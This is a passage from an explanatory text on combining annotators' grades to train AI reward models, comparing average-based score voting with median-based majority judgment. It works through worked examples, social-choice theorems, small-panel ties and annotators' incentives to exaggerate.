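Even good descriptions of the grades mainly support the claim that annotators mean the same thing by each grade. They don't show that the steps between grades are equal, so they justify using a median more readily than an average. One way to look for a common unit outside the scale is to ask people what they would pay for a better response.

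A developer can also estimate each annotator's leniency from the data, using a model such as

$$\text{grade} = \text{quality of the response} + \text{leniency of the annotator} + \text{error}$$

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe several models of this type, some of which also let each person stretch the scale. They object that graders often differ in more complicated ways, and that each person may give too few grades to estimate the corrections. They quote John Langford, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores as program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012 and found it "significantly harmful".

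If nobody grades more than one response, the model can't separate leniency from quality. Suppose the lenient annotator gives A a 4 and the strict annotator gives B a 3. These grades fit qualities of 4 for A and 3 for B, with no difference in leniency. They fit equally well if A's quality is 3 and B's is 4, with the first annotator grading one point too high and the second one point too low.

Comparisons can help determine the scale. Fageot and colleagues propose a model that learns from both grades and comparisons by treating each grade as a comparison with an imaginary response, whose reward serves as a baseline. A comparison of two responses then provides evidence about their order even if nobody graded both. But the model uses the same baseline for all annotators, so a lenient annotator's grades still raise the estimated rewards of the responses that person graded. Giving each annotator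 a separate baseline would correct this, but only for annotators who supply enough grades to estimate it.

### Rescaling each annotator's grades

Instead of estimating leniency, a developer can put every annotator's grades on the same range. A common method sets each person's lowest grade to 0 and highest to 1, and spaces the others in proportion. This removes linear differences in how annotators use the scale, so the method passes the test that score voting failed. By Arrow's theorem, it must violate some other condition, and it violates independence of other options.

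Suppose three annotators grade A and B, and the developer rescales their grades for this prompt before adding them up:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Grade for B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The original grades give a tie, but A wins after rescaling. With only two responses, each annotator's preferred response always gets a 1 and the other a 0, so this is simply majority rule. Now the developer adds a response C, and all three annotators give it a 1:

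| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| B, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is now ahead, although nobody has changed a grade for A or B and everyone agrees that C is the worst. Before C was added, annotator 1's slight preference for A counted as a full point. With C for comparison, that preference shrinks to a quarter of a point, while annotator 3's preference for B shrinks only to two-thirds. We might well prefer the second result, but which result we get depends on whether the language model happened to write a bad third response.

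Rescaling also erases absolute judgments. Balinski and Laraki object that a voter's favorite candidate gets a rescaled score of 1 even if the voter has a low opinion of all the candidates. Likewise, an annotator who considers both responses dangerous and grades them 2 and 1 has the same effect as one who grades them 5 and 1.

If the developer rescales an annotator's grades across hundreds of responses instead of within a single prompt, adding one response makes little difference to the rescaled grades. But rescaling this way assumes that all annotators graded responses of about the same quality. Suppose one annotator averages 4 on easy prompts and another averages 2 on hard medical prompts, where the language model does worse. Subtracting each annotator's average would make the two sets of responses look equally good. Assigning prompts at random prevents this, but prompts that need a specialist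 can't be given to other annotators.

Even if the developer doesn't rescale the grades, independence isn't guaranteed, because annotators may rescale them themselves. An annotator who sees a terrible third response may raise the grades of the other two. Balinski and Laraki accept that no method can avoid Arrow's problem if voters change their grades when candidates join or leave. They propose a fixed, absolute scale, which a developer can support by showing responses one at a time.

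### What a gap between unknown scales can tell us

Wang and Shah prove that grades can contain information beyond the order on each ballot even when nothing is known about annotators' scales, contrary to what people often conclude. They consider two reviewers and two items, with each reviewer grading one item chosen at random. The reviewers agree on which item is better, but each may use any scale that gives better items higher grades. Each ballot has only one grade, so anyone who looks only at the order on each ballot has to guess which item is better, and will be right half the time.

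No fixed rule is certain to beat guessing. If one reviewer's grades are always higher than the other's, choosing the item with the higher grade always selects the lenient reviewer's item, which is better only half the time. A rule that sometimes chooses the item with the lower grade will be wrong at least half the time for some pair of items when both reviewers would give each item the same grade.

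A rule that leaves something to chance can do better. Wang and Shah choose the item with the higher grade with probability

$$\frac{1+w}{2}, \qquad \text{where, for example,}\quad w=\frac{\text{gap}}{1+\text{gap}}$$

A larger gap makes the choice more certain. We can try it on the lenient annotator, who would give A a 4 and B a 5, and the strict one, who would give them a 2 and a 3:

| Assignment | Grades | Gap | Chance of choosing B |
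|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grades A, strict grades B | A 4, B 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Lenient grades B, strict grades A | A 2, B 5 | 3 | 87.5% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule chooses B about 56% of the time. It beats guessing because the gap is larger when the lenient annotator grades the better response. The rule beats guessing whatever the two scales are, as long as both annotators would grade B higher than A.

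With more reviewers, Wang and Shah pair them up, apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote. This always beats guessing. The mean and the median don't guarantee that, however many reviewers there are, but this is a worst-case result. When annotators are drawn at random from a large pool, as in the earlier calculation, a plain average can do very well.

The protection also reduces accuracy when scales do match. In one of their simulations, items had true values between 0 and 1. When both reviewers reported the true values, the rule was right about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher grade would have been right every time. When one reviewer added a full point, the rule was right about 55% of the time, compared with half the time for choosing the higher grade.

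A developer could use this idea without tossing a coin by turning the grades of 4 and 3 into a training label that gives A a 75% chance of being better, instead of a definite win. Averaged over many random assignments, such labels would favor B. But the proof requires annotators to agree on which response is better and to differ only in how they use the scale, so it doesn't cover parents and science teachers who want different explanations. Wang and Shah are also thinking of careful work such as peer review, and warn that people who rush through small tasks may give grades that contradict their own comparisons.

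### The scale can change the grades

Sen's test treats grades of −1, 0 and 1 as equivalent to grades of 0, 1 and 2, because adding 1 converts the first set into the second, but voters use the two scales differently. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* describes an experiment alongside the 2017 French presidential election in which people graded the candidates on several scales. Introducing a negative grade hurt polarizing candidates and major candidates in general, and helped minor ones. One possible reason is that zero looks neutral on a scale with negative grades but is the worst grade on a scale without them, so voters who know little about a candidate may use it differently.

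The length of the scale mattered too. Among scales without negative grades, the longer ones may have disadvantaged polarizing candidates, especially compared with candidates voters hardly knew. Longer scales also gave voters unequal weight, depending on how inclined they were to vote strategically. With grades of 0 and 1, every annotator who grades two responses differently gives one of them a one-point advantage. On a scale from 0 to 20, an annotator who uses both ends can give a 20-point advantage, while one who stays between 8 and 12 can give at most 4 points.

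Annotators may not react as French voters did, but a developer who merges grades from a scale of −2 to 2 with grades from a scale of 1 to 5 shouldn't assume that adding 3 to the first set makes them comparable. The developer can test this by having some annotators grade the same responses on both scales, some days apart.

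## Choosing between the average grade and the median grade

In the main example, three of the five annotators slightly prefer response A, a plain explanation of why the sky is blue, and two strongly prefer response B, a thorough one. A has the higher median grade, 4 to 3, but B has the higher average, 3.4 to 3.0. Score voting, which uses the average, and majority judgment, which uses the median, both meet May's conditions for grades and give a consistent order for any number of responses. A developer needs further conditions to choose between them, and researchers have found some that only the average meets and others that only the median meets.

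### Conditions that only the average meets

Macé (2015), in *Voting with Evaluations*, a working paper that later became a journal article, considers rules that rank all possible lists of grades in one consistent order. On a scale with a fixed set of grades, such as 1 to 5, score voting is the only such rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity, as in May's conditions for grades.
- Strong Pareto: if every annotator grades A at least as high as B, and at least one grades A higher, A ranks above B.
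- Independence of a common increase: if one annotator raises both A and B by one step, and nobody else changes a grade, the order of A and B stays the same.

To prove this, suppose two annotators grade response A 3 and 2, and response B 2 and 3. By anonymity, A and B tie. If the second annotator raises both grades by one step, A has 3 and 3, B has 2 and 4, and they must still tie. In general, one annotator's step up always cancels another's step down, which Macé calls compensation.

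We can use compensation to turn any list of grades into any other with the same total. For example, 5, 3, 1 becomes 4, 3, 2 and then 3, 3, 3. Responses with equal totals therefore tie. If A's total is higher than B's, we can lower some of A's grades until the totals match. A ranks above this lowered version by strong Pareto, and the lowered version ties with B, so A ranks above B.

Each condition rules out something a developer might want to do. Anonymity rules out giving some annotators more weight, and strong Pareto rules out comparing medians without a tie-break. Independence of a common increase rules out unevenly spaced point values. If the five grades are worth 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 points, an annotator who raises both responses by one grade, A from grade 3 to grade 4 and B from grade 2 to grade 3, adds 4 points to A but only 1 to B.

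The last condition also excludes majority judgment. In an earlier example, response A had grades of 4, 4 and 1, and response B had 3, 3 and 5. B won when a fourth annotator gave both responses a 1. If that annotator raises both grades one step at a time until they reach 5, A wins.

D'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem about a shared unit also led to totals, but it assumed that grades could be any number, while Macé's conditions work on a scale with a top and a bottom. In *How to organize evaluation voting?*, Macé says the result is attractive for its simplicity, because a slightly higher grade has the same effect in every situation and people can easily understand how their grades count.

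### Grades on a continuous scale

Some interfaces let annotators place a response anywhere on a slider from 0 to 1. Adding up these grades is called range voting, and Macé proves that it is the only rule that meets the six conditions below when there are at least three annotators:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | As above | Weighting some annotators more |
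| Strong Pareto | As above | Declaring every pair a tie |
| Continuity | If a response ranks at least as high as B throughout a series of ever smaller changes to its grades, it also does so at the limit; the same holds for ranking at most as high | Comparing the lowest grades first |
| Separability | If some annotators give A and B the same grade, changing that shared grade doesn't affect the order | Majority judgment |
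| Contraction invariance | If A and B tie, they still tie after we multiply every grade by the same number between 0 and 1 | Adding up points that rise slowly near both ends of the scale and quickly in the middle |
| Symmetry invariance | If A and B tie, they still tie after we replace every grade x with 1 − x | Adding up squared grades |

The first four conditions imply that each grade has a fixed value and that the response with the highest total value wins. Macé compares the proof to finding how mass is distributed along an uneven stick using only a balance. We find the point where the two sides weigh the same, split each side in the same way, and continue until we know the mass of every part.

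We can measure the value of each grade by finding which responses the rule ties. Suppose grade 0 has value 0 and grade 1 has value 1. We look for a grade x such that a response that two annotators both grade x ties with a response that one of them grades 0 and the other grades 1. The value of x must be one half. Repeating the step between 0 and x, and between x and 1, gives the grades worth one quarter and three quarters. Further repetition and continuity determine the values of the remaining grades. By separability, the other annotators' grades don't affect these comparisons as long as each of those annotators gives both responses the same grade.

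The last two conditions make each grade's value equal to the grade itself. Grades of 0 and 1 tie with some pair of equal grades, z and z. Replacing every grade x with 1 − x turns the first pair into 1 and 0, which is the same pair in a different order, so z must equal 1 − z, and z is 0.5. Multiplying these grades by one half shows that 0.25 and 0.25 tie with 0 and 0.5, so the value of 0.25 is one quarter. The same method works for every smaller fraction.

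Separability implies less when the scale is short. With two or three grades, it still implies a fixed value for each grade, given anonymity and strong Pareto. But Macé gives an example with two annotators and four grades in which a rule meets all three conditions, yet no fixed values could produce its ranking. The rule ranks grades of 1 and 3 below 2 and 2, grades of 2 and 3 below 1 and 4, and grades of 2 and 4 below 3 and 3. If each grade had a fixed value, the three lower pairs would have a smaller total than the three higher pairs. But the totals must be equal, because both sets of pairs contain one 1, two 2s, two 3s and one 4. A developer with a five-step scale therefore needs a stronger condition than separability to justify adding up points.

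### What happens when another annotator joins

Participation means that an extra annotator who grades A higher than B can't turn a win for A into a win for B. Score voting has this property if the new annotator grades both responses, because they add more to A's total than to B's. The property can fail if they grade only one. If A has grades of 5, 5 and 4, its average is 4.67, which beats a B that averages 4.6. An annotator who grades only A and gives it a 4 lowers A's average to 4.5, and B moves ahead.

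Median rules can violate participation even when everyone grades both responses. In an example from Laslier, a group of friends is choosing between two restaurants by their median grades. Nine friends have voted when two more arrive, who both grade A "Excellent" and B "Very good". The table shows how many friends gave each grade:

| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Quite good | Acceptable | Mediocre | To be rejected |
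|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nine friends | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, nine friends | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A, all eleven | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B, all eleven | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With nine friends, the median is the fifth-highest grade, which is "Quite good" for A and "Acceptable" for B, so A wins. When two newcomers who both prefer A join, the median becomes the sixth-highest of eleven grades. A's median is still "Quite good", but B's rises to "Good", so B wins.

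The newcomers' preference between the restaurants doesn't matter here. Adding two high grades to each list moves both medians up by one place among the original grades. In A's list, the next grade is the same as the old median, but in B's it is two steps higher. If the newcomers had graded both restaurants "Excellent", B would still have won, and if they had graded both "Acceptable", A would have won.

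Balinski and Laraki consider this a minor problem. They argue that it is less likely than a tie under majority rule, and that every method that always elects the Condorcet winner can have the same problem. The first point is reassuring for a national election, but much less so for five annotators, whose votes often tie. The second applies only with several options, because with two responses an extra vote for A can never hurt A under majority rule.

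Balinski and Laraki also report that the only grade-based rules that avoid the problem are those that add up points. So a developer who insists on participation has to use points, although the steps between them could be uneven. Annotators are paid to take part, so the developer doesn't need to worry that they will stay away for strategic reasons. The more likely problem is that extra grades collected to confirm a result will reverse it, even though the new annotators agree with it.

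### How majority judgment works

When two medians are equal, majority judgment removes one median grade from each response and compares again, using the lower middle grade when an even number remain. Suppose A has grades of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, and B has grades of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2:

| | A's grades | A's median | B's grades | B's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 4, 4, 3, 1 | 4 | 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 | 4 |
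| After one removal | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 2 |

A wins, although B has the higher average (3.6 versus 3.4). With five annotators, the procedure compares the third-highest grades first, then the fourth, second, fifth and first. With three annotators, it compares the middle grades, then the lowest, then the highest.

Balinski and Laraki justify comparing the lower grade first by looking at how closely annotators agree. The grades on either side of A's median are 4 and 3, and those on either side of B's are 5 and 2. Neither pair is better at both positions, but A's grades are closer together, so there is more consensus about A.

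When there are many voters, a simpler calculation is almost always enough. For each response, we find the median grade, the share of grades above it, p, and the share below it, q. Balinski and Laraki call these three values the response's majority-gauge. The response with the higher median wins. If the medians are equal, we look at the largest of the four shares:

$$A \text{ wins if the largest is } p_A \text{ or } q_B, \qquad B \text{ wins if it is } p_B \text{ or } q_A$$

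When two candidates share a median grade, the largest group of voters who graded either candidate above or below it decides the result. In the 2012 French election poll, both François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou had a median of "Good". About 45.1% of voters graded Hollande above "Good" and 43.3% graded him below it. For Bayrou, the shares were 34.1% and 40.7%. The largest of the four shares is the 45.1% who graded Hollande above the median, so he ranks higher.

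### Agreement with the majority on polarized pairs

The main argument for the median is a theorem about polarized pairs. A pair is polarized if no annotator grades both responses higher than a colleague does. The blue-sky pair is polarized. The three annotators who slightly prefer A give it a 4 and give B a 3, and the other two give A a 1 or a 2 and B a 4, so anyone who grades A lower than a colleague grades B the same or higher.

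Balinski and Laraki prove that the majority-gauge rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions for grades, transitivity and independence of other options, and also agrees with majority rule on every polarized pair when neither method produces a tie.

To prove this, we take any two responses, A and B. The rule can use only the grades of these two, by independence, and only their grade distributions, by the theorem in the earlier section on grades. We can therefore reassign each response's grades among the annotators without changing the result. We give the first annotator A's highest grade and B's lowest, the second A's second-highest and B's second-lowest, and so on. This makes the pair polarized, so the rule must choose whichever response wins a majority vote on the rearranged grades.

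We now need to show that this vote has the same winner as the majority-gauge. A's grades never rise along the line and B's never fall, so the annotators who prefer A come first, then any who are indifferent, then those who prefer B. The indifferent annotators must all have given the same grade, because if one gave both responses a 4 and the next gave both a 3, B's grade would have fallen.

Suppose more than half of the annotators prefer A, and the last of them in the line gives A a 4 and B a 3. Everyone earlier in the line gives A at least a 4 and B at most a 3. Together with the last annotator, they are a majority, so A's median is at least 4 and B's is at most 3. A therefore wins under the majority-gauge too.

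Now suppose fewer than half prefer A and fewer than half prefer B. The middle of the line then falls among the indifferent annotators, and both medians equal the grade they gave, say 3. Everyone who prefers A must give A more than a 3, or B less than a 3, or both. The annotators who give A more than a 3 are all at the front of the line, and so are those who give B less than a 3. The larger of these two groups therefore contains everyone who prefers A, which gives

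$$\text{share preferring } A=\max(p_A,q_B),\qquad \text{share preferring } B=\max(p_B,q_A)$$

A wins the vote exactly when the largest of the four shares is p<sub>A</sub> or q<sub>B</sub>, which is the majority-gauge rule. The theorem excludes the case where exactly half of the annotators prefer one response.

Whenever the majority-gauge produces a winner, majority judgment produces the same one. Balinski and Laraki say the majority-gauge will almost certainly produce a winner with more than a hundred voters and six or seven grades, and that in practice it has been enough with 19 voters and fewer.

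The blue-sky pair is polarized, so by the theorem the median has to agree with the majority, and both choose A. The average chooses B, so score voting doesn't meet the new condition.

It also shows what happens when a pair isn't polarized. An earlier variation kept the same grade distributions but paired the grades as (4, 4), (4, 4), (4, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 3), with A's grade first. B won the majority vote two to one. Rearranging these grades into a polarized pair gives back the original example, in which A wins three to two. Any rule covered by the theorem must therefore choose A in both cases, even though B wins the majority vote in the variation.

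The theorem assumes the scale has enough grades for annotators to show every preference. Balinski and Laraki illustrate this with the grades of the far-right Marine Le Pen and the far-left Philippe Poutou in the same poll. When the full seven-step grades are rearranged into a polarized pair, Poutou leads by 47.6% to 46.1%. If the ballot had recorded only whether a candidate was "Good" or better, Le Pen would have won by 32.2% to 13.7%.

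### Should a rule follow the majority on polarized pairs?

Balinski and Laraki argue that majority rule makes the most sense when a pair is polarized. Annotators can't reach a consensus on such a pair, because the more someone likes one response, the less they like the other. The theorem also implies that the majority never chooses a dominated response in a polarized pair, so the domination paradox doesn't arise. Voters are most tempted to exaggerate when they disagree this sharply, and under majority rule exaggeration can't change the result.

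But a polarized pair can still have a lukewarm majority and an intense minority. In one of Balinski and Laraki's examples, four voters grade one candidate "Good" and the other "Fair", while three grade the first "Poor" and the second "Excellent". The pair is polarized, so the first candidate wins under both majority rule and majority judgment. If the scale's seven grades are worth 0 to 6 points, the second candidate has the higher average, about 3.3 to 2.1. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that this is a typical example of what Dahl had in mind. A developer who collects grades to keep a lukewarm majority from overriding an intense minority has little reason to accept a condition that makes the majority's choice win whenever a pair is polarized.

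In the same poll, the two approaches rank Le Pen and Poutou in opposite orders. When their grades are rearranged into a polarized pair, the majority prefers Poutou, but Le Pen's average is much higher, about 1.7 points to 1.0. Almost 23% of voters graded Le Pen "Very Good" or better, compared with 6% for Poutou. Both have a median grade of "Poor", but Poutou ranks higher because slightly more voters gave Le Pen the lowest grade than graded her above "Poor".

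Completely polarized pairs are also rare, as Balinski and Laraki admit. In the real poll answers, they could find a polarized pattern covering 47% of voters for Hollande and Sarkozy, and 73% for Le Pen and Poutou. Two responses to the same prompt are probably polarized less often than two politicians. A lenient annotator tends to grade both responses higher than a strict annotator does, and one such pair of annotators is enough to break the pattern.

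The theorem still covers ordinary pairs, because only the grade distributions count and we can always rearrange the grades among annotators. Someone who thinks it matters which annotator gave which grade can reject this rearrangement. But score voting also uses only the distributions, so this objection isn't a reason to prefer the average.

### Whether the average needs equal steps

The main objection to score voting is that it treats every step on the scale as equally important. In Macé's proof, two 3s must be worth the same as a 2 and a 4, or a 1 and a 5. If a 1 means that a response contains a dangerous error, a developer may well prefer a response with two 3s to one with a 1 and a 5.

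Balinski and Laraki conclude that averages are meaningless on most scales and that a developer should use medians. A developer could also keep adding up points but space the grades unevenly. This still satisfies separability and participation, and violates only the condition that raising every grade by the same number of steps leaves the order unchanged.

The developer can choose the points by applying the balance method to a few hypothetical responses. For example, if a response graded 3 and 3 would be better than one graded 1 and 5, a 3 should get more points than the average of a 1 and a 5. The points then reflect the developer's policy about which responses to favor, which is easier to defend than a claim about how far apart the grades are in annotators' minds. Averaging the points still requires annotators to mean roughly the same thing by each grade, but so does taking the median.

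We can also check whether unequal steps would change a result. In the blue-sky pair, A's grades are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 and B's are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. If s<sub>12</sub> is the value of the step from 1 to 2, and so on, A's total minus B's is

$$s_{34}-s_{12}-2s_{23}$$

If every step is 1, this is −2, so B wins. If the two lower steps are equal, A wins only when the step from 3 to 4 is more than three times as large as either of them. A developer who finds such a large step implausible can choose B without knowing the exact step sizes.

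### What the median leaves out

Laslier objects to the median mainly because it ignores half of the annotators. A response's median is the lowest grade it gets from the half of the annotators who like it most. Choosing the response with the highest median therefore gives some half of the group the highest possible minimum grade, however low the other annotators' grades are.

Laslier illustrates this with voters spread along a line from left to right who prefer candidates close to their own position. The same thing happens if responses differ only in length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and annotators' grades fall with the distance from their ideal length. The ideal lengths of 49% of the annotators are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and those of the other 51% between 0.5 and 1. A response with a length of about 0.51 beats any other in a majority vote, but a response with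 a length of about 0.75, in the middle of the slightly larger group, has the highest median grade.

The median grades of these two responses are almost the same. Half of the annotators are within 0.245 of the longer response, and half are within 0.250 of the middle one. But the average distance is about 0.31 for the longer response and 0.25 for the middle one, because the longer response is far from what the other half wants. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median grades would probably tie, but training on more precise grades could push a language model toward the longer response.

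Another of Laslier's examples, which comes from the mathematician Warren Smith, uses grades from 0 to 20 for the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election:

| | 49% of voters | 3% of voters | 48% of voters | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Nader | 6 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Bush | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9.6 |

Nader has the highest median, although 97% of voters give him a 6 or less. Gore wins a majority vote against either of the others and has the highest average.

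The median can also go against a nearly unanimous preference, as in the earlier example where 100 of 101 voters preferred the losing candidate. Balinski and Laraki reply to such criticism that agreeing with the majority on every pair isn't always desirable, and that most well-known alternatives, including score voting and the Borda rule, don't do so either. This is a good answer when the majority is narrow but less convincing when almost everyone agrees, because on a five-step scale the average can't overrule more than 80% of the annotators.

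These examples are also why the name "majority judgment" is controversial. Balinski and Laraki chose it because a majority supports the median grade of a single response. If the median is 4, at least half of the annotators gave the response a 4 or more, and at least half gave it a 4 or less. Laslier accepts the analogy for summarizing one set of grades, but he argues that the name is misleading for a voting rule, since people usually expect a "majority" choice between two options to be the one that most voters prefer. A developer who reports results from this rule should probably call it a median rule, so that readers don't assume most annotators preferred the winner.

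### Panels of three to five annotators

Most projects collect only a few grades for each response, which makes the theorem about polarized pairs much weaker. The theorem does not apply when the vote on the rearranged grades is tied, and such ties are rare in a large electorate but common in a small panel.

We can estimate how common ties are for two responses of similar quality. Suppose each grade is a 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and all the grades are independent. The chances of a tie are then:

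| | Three annotators | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Equal medians | 41% | 49% |
| No winner under the majority-gauge | 32% | 26% |
| Equal averages | 16% | 13% |
| Tie under majority judgment | 7% | 3% |

Median grades often tie when two responses are close in quality, and less often when one is clearly better. The majority-gauge breaks only some of these ties. Majority judgment almost always picks a winner, but in about a quarter of the close pairs with five annotators, that winner depends on a tie-break that the theorem doesn't require.

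A developer with five annotators could reverse majority judgment's tie-break, comparing the third-highest grades first, then the second, fourth, first and fifth. This rule agrees with the majority-gauge whenever the majority-gauge produces a winner, so it meets all the theorem's conditions. But if response A has grades of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1 and response B has 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2, the reversed rule chooses B, while majority judgment chooses A. The theorem permits either result because the rearranged vote is tied at two to two, with one annotator indifferent. The developer has to decide whether to prioritize avoiding low grades or earning high ones.

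In a small panel, the median can also favor a response that only one annotator prefers. In one of Laslier's examples, three voters give A grades of 20, 9 and 9 out of 20, and give B grades of 11, 0 and 10. Two of them prefer A by 9 points each, and the third prefers B by 1 point. B has the higher median, 10 against 9, but A has the higher average, about 12.7 against 7.

Violations of participation are just as easy to produce. Suppose four annotators give A grades of 5, 3, 3 and 2 and B grades of 4, 4, 2 and 2. The lower middle grade is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A wins under majority judgment. The developer thinks the result is close and adds a fifth annotator, who prefers A and gives it a 5 and B a 4. A's median stays at 3 but B's rises to 4, so B wins. Under score voting, A wins both times, by 3.25 to 3.0 and then 3.6 to 3.2. A developer who uses a median rule with so few annotators should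 fix the panel size and the tie-break before collecting any grades, because either one can determine the winner.

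## Guarding against annotators who exaggerate

The choice between the average and the median also depends on whether annotators report their grades honestly. An annotator who wants one response to win can exaggerate by keeping the two responses in their honest order but moving their grades further apart. Rules that use grades can reward this, but a majority vote between two responses does not, because it ignores the size of the gap.

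### Who has a reason to exaggerate

Exaggeration is probably a small problem among paid annotators, because they usually earn the same whichever response wins, don't see each other's grades and don't know how the developer will combine them. Carelessness is more likely. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may also have ideological motives. Someone with strong political views might grade answers about an election to try to change what the model tells voters.

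The risk is greater when feedback comes from the public. A company may want a chatbot to recommend its products, and an organized group can submit many grades. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that developers can't check anonymous users with contracts, performance tests or questions that have known answers. Votes on Arena, a public comparison site, help train NVIDIA's reward models. In simulations of the site, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes could change a model's rank, although the site's operators knew of no such attempt at the time.

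### What exaggeration does to an average

In the blue-sky example, three annotators slightly prefer response A, which has the higher median, and two strongly prefer response B, which has the higher average. Suppose annotator 1, who honestly grades A 4 and B 3, reports 5 and 1 instead. A's average rises to 3.2 and B's falls to 3.0, so A wins under score voting. The other annotators can do the same:

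| Who exaggerates | Average for A | Average for B | Median for A | Median for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotators 1, 4 and 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotators 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Everyone | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5 | 1 |

When everyone exaggerates, each supporter of A adds 4 points to A's lead and each supporter of B subtracts 4. Score voting then gives the same result as majority rule, and the developer loses the information about intensity that was the reason for collecting grades. If only some annotators exaggerate, they take influence away from the honest ones.

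Much the same happens when people want to influence a single average. In *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, LeGrand and Cytron use the example of five critics who rated the film *Videodrome* 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, for an average of 0.716. If the most generous critic wants the average to be 0.88, he or she can raise it to 0.74 by reporting 1. If all the critics keep adjusting their ratings to bring the average closer to their own opinions, they can end up at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the average the second critic wanted, 0.7.

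Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that this pattern is general. They consider people who each want an average to be as close as possible to their own target. If all the targets differ and nobody can do better by changing only their own report, at most one person's report is strictly between the ends of the scale, and that person gets exactly the average they wanted. To get there by adjusting their reports in turn, people need to see each other's latest reports but not each other's targets. Annotators who work separately can't see those reports. But under score voting with two responses, an annotator who cares only about which one wins doesn't need to know anything about the other annotators, because exaggerating fully can never hurt their favorite.

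Li and colleagues also explain why organizations keep using averages: they can be more accurate when people are honest, they give weight to extreme opinions, and they are easy to explain. Some sports compromise by dropping extreme scores. Balinski and Laraki describe the rule in diving, which drops the highest and lowest of five judges' scores. Applying this rule separately to each response in our example gives both responses an average of 3.33, whether or not annotator 1 exaggerates. But if annotators 1 and 2 both exaggerate, the rule drops only one of their two grades for each response, and A wins.

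### The median of a single response

If an annotator only wants response A's median grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think it deserves, grading honestly is always one of their best strategies. Suppose A's grades are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1, so its median is 4. The annotator who gave the 2 would like a lower median, but changing the 2 to a 1 leaves the median at 4, and giving A a higher grade can't lower it. Similarly, an annotator who wants a higher median has already graded A above the median, so raising their grade won't change the median, and lowering their grade can't increase it.

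The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that medians are strategy-proof, meaning no one gains by misreporting their preferred value, as long as each person is less satisfied the further the result moves from that value. Balinski and Laraki add that medians are also strategy-proof for groups. If several annotators think A deserves more than its median, they can't raise the median even by coordinating their grades.

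According to Li and colleagues, Moulin's work shows that the strategy-proof rules for this problem are exactly the generalized medians, which can include fixed extra grades. For example, a developer with three annotators could add two grades of 3 to every response before taking the median. The result would then differ from 3 only if all three annotators graded the response above 3 or all three graded it below 3. No annotator could push a response to an extreme alone, but any one of them could prevent the other two from doing so.

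### Why a ranking is easier to manipulate

An annotator who wants B to beat A doesn't care whether either median is accurate. An earlier variation of the blue-sky example shows how this changes the incentive. It has the same grade distributions, but different annotators gave the grades:

| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grade for B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

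A wins under majority judgment, with a median of 4 against B's 3. Annotator 4 prefers B and can raise B's grade from 3 to 5. This raises B's median to 4, which ties with A's. Majority judgment breaks the tie by removing one median grade from each response, then comparing a 2 for A with a 3 for B, so B wins. The annotator gets the winner they prefer, even though B's median has moved away from the 3 they think B deserves.

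Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule can avoid this problem completely if it meets May's conditions for grades, transitivity and independence of other options. Suppose a rule meets these conditions and nobody can ever gain by misreporting. For any two responses A and B, let the annotators who prefer A change their grades to 5 for A and 1 for B, one at a time. By positive responsiveness, no change can hurt A. No change can help A either, because the annotator who made it would have gained by misreporting, so the result must stay the same. The same applies when B's supporters give B a 5 and A a 1. Indifferent annotators keep their grades.

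If A has more supporters, its grades now dominate B's, so it must win. If A and B have the same number of supporters, their grade distributions are identical, so they must tie. The result hasn't changed at any step, so the rule must have agreed with majority rule from the start. But majority rule can produce a cycle among three responses, which contradicts transitivity.

The majority-gauge, the simplified version of majority judgment, still offers partial protection. Balinski and Laraki prove that if A is ahead and an annotator prefers B, the annotator may be able to improve B's majority-gauge or worsen A's, but never both. An annotator who can improve B's must have graded B no higher than B's median, because a grade above the median already counts fully in B's favor. They graded A lower still, and A's median is at least as high as B's, so their grade for A is already below A's median and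 lowering it further has no effect. Under score voting, by contrast, annotator 1 in the blue-sky example could raise A's average and lower B's at the same time.

### Full protection on polarized pairs

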